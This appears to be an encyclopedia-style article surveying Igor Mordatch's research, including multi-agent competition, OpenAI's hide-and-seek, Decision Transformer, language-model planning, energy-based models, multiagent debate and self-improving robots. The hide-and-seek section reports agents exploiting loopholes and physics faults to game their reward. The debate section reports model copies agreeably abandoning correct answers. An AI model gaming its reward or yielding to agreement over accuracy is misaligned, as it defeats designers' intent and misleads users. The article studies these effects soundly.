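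Competition can also give agents ever harder tasks. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and three colleagues, including Mordatch, again as last author, set simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" against each other in games such as sumo and penalty kicks. The agents were at first also rewarded for basic skills like standing, but this reward faded until only the result of the match counted. They learned to tackle, duck, block and feint. Humanoid wrestlers trained against randomly chosen versions from the more recent half of their opponent's history won 63% of test matches, against 25% for those that always faced the latest version. In the weakest simulated wind, an agent trained in sumo stayed upright for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for one trained only to walk. Quartz's *When AI learns to sumo wrestle* reported that the team did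 not know whether an agent that feinted had predicted that the trick would work or had stumbled on it and received a reward.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) combined competition between teams with cooperation within them. Mordatch was the last of seven authors. A contribution note credits him with supervising the research and leading the team, and with conceiving the project alongside Baker and Bob McGrew. This note is the best evidence of his own role in any of the large OpenAI projects. The paper, which appeared at a conference in 2020, lists his address as Google Brain and states that he did the work at OpenAI, so he had changed employers by then.

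One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The physics engine is MuJoCo, which Mordatch's doctoral supervisor, Todorov, helped to create. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

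Each new strategy made the other team's old one inadequate. The game counts below are approximate. They come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which is from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Stage | New strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
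| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | 458 million |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The progression was consistent across three training runs, but it depended on varied arenas and a lot of computation. With no walls and one agent per team, only two stages appeared. The progression also depended on the critic's access to the full state of the environment, an idea shared with MADDPG. With the same computing budget, agents whose critics received only the agents' own observations never got past the third stage.

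To find out whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned general skills, the team retrained them on five new tasks. It compared them with agents that started from scratch and with agents first trained by count-based exploration, which rewards reaching situations an agent has rarely visited. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploration agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. Although they had built shelters for millions of games, they learned to build one around an object more slowly than the agents that started from scratch, but reached the same final score. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages.

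Baker and colleagues suggested that the skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. This weakens the larger hope Mordatch expressed in a December 2019 talk, *Multi-Agent Interaction and Online Optimization in AI*. According to the NeurIPS abstract, he argued that training on specified tasks limits how complex behavior can become, and that interaction between agents could remove the limit. Hide-and-seek shows that competition can generate a series of new problems without a person designing each one. But Baker and colleagues conceded that this game probably ends at six stages, and the agents' solutions mostly did not carry over to other tasks. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist outside the project, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" after similar successes in video games.

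The study is also an early example of agents finding loopholes. Box surfing works because an agent can push itself along even when its feet are off the ground, so if it holds the box beneath it, both move. Packt Hub repeated OpenAI's list of other surprises. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders sometimes took a box and ran away with it endlessly. They also used faults in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves upward by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, they pushed the frozen seekers into a corner and boxed them in, instead of building a large fort around the food as the researchers expected.

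These cases are good evidence that a strong optimizer will use whatever the rules and the simulator allow, including things the designers did not know they had allowed. A 10-point penalty for leaving the arena dealt with the running, but a designer can only add such a penalty after noticing the problem. The study is much weaker evidence about agents with aims of their own. Every exploit served the reward the researchers had written, and the experiments did not test whether the agents knew a tactic was unwanted or would conceal it. The agents also transferred poorly to new tasks, so there is little reason to think they would carry an exploit into a different setting.

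### Conventions among language models

Agents built on language models begin with a shared language, so a group of them has less to invent, but it could still develop habits that no one chose. In one possible game, such agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a list. A pair gains points if the names match and loses points if they don't, and each agent remembers only its own recent rounds. If the agents tend to repeat names that have worked, a name that gets an early lead by chance will match more often, and the whole group may settle on it. Testing the agents one at a time beforehand might not reveal which name would win. Unlike Mordatch's agents, these would not change their network weights as they played, so the convention would depend entirely on what each agent remembered of earlier rounds.

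## Sequence models, planning and debate at Google

The hide-and-seek agents learned their strategies over hundreds of millions of games, far more practice than a physical robot can get. Much of Mordatch's work at Google therefore starts from existing data, such as game logs, robot demonstrations and text from the web.

### Control as sequence prediction

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot try anything new. The usual methods estimate how much future reward each action will bring and favor the actions with the highest estimates. If the estimate is too high for an action that is rare in the recordings, the policy may choose that action because of the error, with no new experience to correct it.

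Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, replaced these estimates with sequence prediction. Mordatch and Aravind Srinivas advised the project equally. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads each episode as a sequence

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T,

where s is a state, a is an action, and R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the total reward from step t to the end:

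R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

If the rewards in a three-step episode are 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2. The network learns to predict each recorded action from the current state, the return-to-go and the recent past. In effect, it learns how agents acted in episodes that went well and in ones that went badly. To use the network, a person sets a high target return, such as 3. If the first action earns 1, the program lowers the target to 2 and the network predicts the next action.

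Trained on recordings of three simulated walking and running bodies, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert policy scores 100. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading conventional method, averaged 63.9. The advantage was largest when rewards came late. In one task, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to get a reward at a door in the third. After training on 10,000 episodes of random movement, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. Across four Atari games, Decision Transformer beat CQL on two, came close on Pong and lost on Qbert by 15.4 to 104.2, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

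Part of this success comes from imitating good examples. On eight of the movement datasets, a network that copied only the best tenth of the recordings averaged 56.7, against 56.1 for Decision Transformer. On Atari, where there was much less data, the same method did far worse than Decision Transformer (28.5 against 267.5 on Breakout), so mediocre episodes are useful when good ones are scarce.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists trajectory stitching as the method's central limitation. Suppose one recording goes efficiently from A to B and then wanders off, while another starts badly but goes efficiently from B to C. A conventional method can join the two good halves because it values B by the best outcome that can follow. Decision Transformer's training data contains no episode that starts at A and earns the full reward, so a request for that reward matches nothing in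 the data. Separately, if a foolish bet happened to succeed in the recordings, a request for a high return may produce the same bet. Chen and colleagues left such random settings to future work. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that only the latest return-to-go matters for the next action, and that feeding in the earlier ones can reduce performance.

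### Household plans from language models

Decision Transformer used a language model's architecture but none of its knowledge. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the knowledge in existing language models was enough to plan household tasks without further training. Mordatch was again a joint advisor. The team gave a model one example of a task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and the model wrote the steps for the new task.

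The plans were often sensible but rarely usable. The simulated home, VirtualHome, accepts 47,522 exact steps, such as "open fridge", and a phrase like "microwave the chocolate milk" is not one of them. The team therefore used a second language model, f, to convert each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity between a proposed phrase p and an allowed step a is

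C(p, a) = f(p)·f(a) / (‖f(p)‖ ‖f(a)‖),

which reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. For each step, the planning model proposes several phrases. The program picks the allowed step with the best combination of similarity and the probability that the planning model gave the phrase. It then adds that allowed step to the plan before asking for the next one, so later steps build on something the simulator can carry out. The program also chooses the opening example by similarity. For "apply lotion", it chose "shave".

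The team tested 88 tasks, and ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task.

| Source of the plan | Can be executed | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3, mapped to allowed steps | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex, free text | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex, mapped to allowed steps | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% |

Mapping made most plans executable but lowered correctness by 10 to 12 points. Each correctness figure has a standard error of 5 to 8 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though correctness fell for both models. Huang and colleagues attributed the drop to compound instructions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and to plans that stopped early because the simulator had no suitable step. GPT-3's lead over people is less impressive than it looks because the people had to write within the simulator's limited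 vocabulary. The planner received no observations of the room, and the researchers assumed that another controller would handle the physical movement.

### Energy-based models

Mordatch's longest collaboration of this period, with Yilun Du, began with a different way to search for an answer. dblp lists an earlier paper that Mordatch wrote alone, *Concept Learning with Energy-Based Models* (2018). In these models, the score that the network gives an answer x is called its energy, E(x), and good answers have low energy. To produce an answer, the program starts from a random guess and repeatedly moves it downhill:

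xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − λ∇E(xₖ) + noise.

Here ∇E is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, λ is the step size, and the noise helps the search try different answers. Trajectory optimization also minimizes a cost function, but a person writes that function, whereas an energy-based model learns its energy function from examples.

Energies can also be added. If one network gives low energy to pictures of red things and another to pictures of cubes, their sum is low only for red cubes, even if neither network has seen one. Du, Li and Mordatch applied this idea to images in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models* (2020). For example, let one energy be (x − 3)², which is lowest when an object is 3 units to the right, and the other (y − 1)², which is lowest when it is 1 unit up. Starting from (0, 0), with λ = 0.25 and no noise, the first step leads to (1.5, 0.5) and the second to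 (2.25, 0.75). The total energy falls from 10 to 2.5 to 0.625 as the object approaches (3, 1), the only point where both energies are lowest. Adding energies treats the concepts as independent, which can fail when one concept changes what another looks like.

### Multiagent debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, also improved an answer over several steps, but used conversation between copies of a language model instead of an energy. In the first round, the copies answer a question independently. In the second, each copy receives the others' answers and reasoning and is told to use them as advice in updating its own answer. Further rounds repeat this with the latest answers. The copies usually converge on one answer, but unlike an ideal downhill search, the method does not guarantee that any quantity falls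 at each step.

Most experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. In the reflection condition, a single copy criticized and revised its own answer.

| Task | One copy | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | not tested | 73.8% |
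| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |

The gain on arithmetic is large. The grade-school mathematics test had only 100 problems, so the four-point lead over voting there is about the size of the standard errors. On arithmetic, accuracy rose with more copies of the model, and with more rounds of debate up to about four. Prompts that made the copies less likely to change their answers led to slower agreement but better final answers.

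Debate can reach an answer that no model gave at first, which a vote can't do. In one problem, a 200 GB download runs at 2 GB per minute, stops 40% of the way through for a 20-minute restart, and then has to start over. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's reasoning, ChatGPT gave the right answer of 160 minutes, which is 40 before the restart, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download.

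Debate can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In another problem, someone reports a concert audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. The answer is 48/1.2 = 40, and one of two copies got it right. The other took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. In the second round the first copy dropped its correct answer, and by the third both had settled on 38. Du and colleagues acknowledged that copies could confidently agree on a wrong answer, and suggested that training on human feedback may have made the models too agreeable. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between independent answers.

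### Debate against voting at equal cost

The 2023 comparison of debate with voting was uneven because debate used more answers. Three copies of a model debating for two rounds produce six answers, while a vote among three copies needs only three. Later researchers asked whether debate would still do better if voting used the same number of answers.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the most extensive of these tests, with 23 small open models. They compared three agents debating for three rounds with a majority vote over nine independent answers. Debate beat a single answer on three of four automatically scored tasks, by 3.3 to 6.6 points. It tied with the vote on three tasks and lost on commonsense questions, 78.3% to 80.6%. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the vote, mostly because agents reread one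 another's answers. Du and colleagues had reported a clear gain on biographies, but in this study debate raised the accuracy of checkable claims only from 54.6% to 55.6%, though the two studies scored biographies differently.

One explanation, which Ferreira and colleagues credit to Choi and colleagues (2025), is that debate behaves like a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one. If three of five copies have the right answer, on average three of five will still have it after another round. Some copies correct their mistakes and others abandon correct answers, so a vote before the debate would do as well. This explanation is incomplete, because Ferreira and colleagues found that helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones. But nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange, and generating nine independent answers with the same budget worked at least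 as well.

Other results vary by task. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), more rounds before the vote lowered accuracy on questions that need multi-step reasoning. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses canceling out. The strongest evidence for debate here comes from *MADIAVE* (2025), a study of inferring unstated product attributes. With ten model calls each, debate scored 87.9%, voting 86.7% and a single answer 85.7%.

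Debate therefore improves on a single answer, but most of the improvement probably comes from asking several times. Du and colleagues do not appear to have directly answered the objection that debate should be compared with methods that use the same amount of computation. The strongest tests against debate used small models, so it is unclear whether more capable ones gain more from reading one another's reasoning.

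These results provide little evidence about a safety proposal that is also called debate. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue against each other while a human judges them. They wanted to help people supervise systems whose work is hard to check, and hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. In Mordatch's procedure, the copies cooperate, no human judges them and none of them wins. According to Ferreira and colleagues' review of later experiments, the safety version has done best when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Identical copies answering the same question all have the same information.

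### Learning from debates

Debate takes several times as much computation as a single answer every time someone uses it. Du and colleagues suggested training models on the results, and Subramaniam and colleagues did so in *Multiagent Finetuning*. They started with six identical copies of a model. Three wrote first answers, and three acted as critics in the later round. The method used no answer key and treated the majority answer at the end of each debate as correct. Each writer then trained on its own first answers that matched the majority. Each critic trained on debates that ended at the majority answer, including some that had started from a different one. Because each copy learned from different examples, the copies developed different styles.

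Training used 500 problems and testing used another 500. On competition mathematics problems from the three easiest of five levels, the small model Phi-3 scored 45.6% alone, 53.4% with ordinary debate and 58.8% after one cycle of training. After five cycles it reached 66.0%. Mistral, a weaker model, rose from 16.6% alone to 28.2%. When the team trained a single model on debate results, its accuracy stopped improving after one cycle and then fell.

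That contrast over five cycles is the best evidence for using specialized copies. After one cycle, three identical trained copies of Phi-3 scored 56.8% when they debated, only two points below the specialized ones and within the margin of error. Mistral's improvement is also puzzling because its debates reached the right answer only 18.2% of the time on the test problems. If the training problems were similar, most of the "correct" answers it learned from were wrong. The training may have taught it to reason more consistently as well as to find particular answers. The method needs a lot of memory and computation because it stores and runs several models. Experiments with open models needed four high-end graphics processors, and running the models took 12 to 24 hours.

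### Robots that practice on their own

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* applies self-training to robots, where the difficulty is knowing whether an attempt worked. Mordatch supervised the project equally with Pannag Sanketi. The team began with a model that had learned from images and text on the web, and trained it on human demonstrations to do two things: choose the next action, and predict how many steps remain until the goal. If d(o, g) is the predicted number of steps from observation o to goal g, the reward for an action is

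r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

If a push reduces the estimate from 20 steps to 17, the robot receives a reward of 3. If it then drops the object and the estimate rises to 30, it receives −13. When the estimate is close to zero, the robot treats the task as done. The estimate is closely related to return-to-go, which is minus the number of steps left if each step before the goal has a reward of −1. A person gives Decision Transformer that number as a target, whereas these robots predict it and use it to measure their own progress.

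In a simulated task of pushing blocks around a table, practice that added 10% to the robot time raised success from 45% to 75%. Eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. On real robots, about 20 hours of practice raised success from roughly 63% to 87%, and one person could supervise three or four robots at once. The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which was not in the demonstrations. After eight hours on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%. The robots had learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips, because pushing elsewhere made it spin.

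The starting policies used the same design as RT-2. Other researchers had also tested RT-2 on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from 21 institutions.

The robots still needed a person to return fallen blocks to the table. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a socket, the cameras could not show whether the peg was fully in, so the team had to add a reward for true success. The step estimates may also be unreliable for kinds of failure that don't appear in the demonstrations. Most importantly, success rates could fall if practice continued after they had peaked. The team did not establish why, but a likely cause, which Chen and colleagues had described in 2021, is that a policy that optimizes a learned estimate can come to exploit the estimate's errors.
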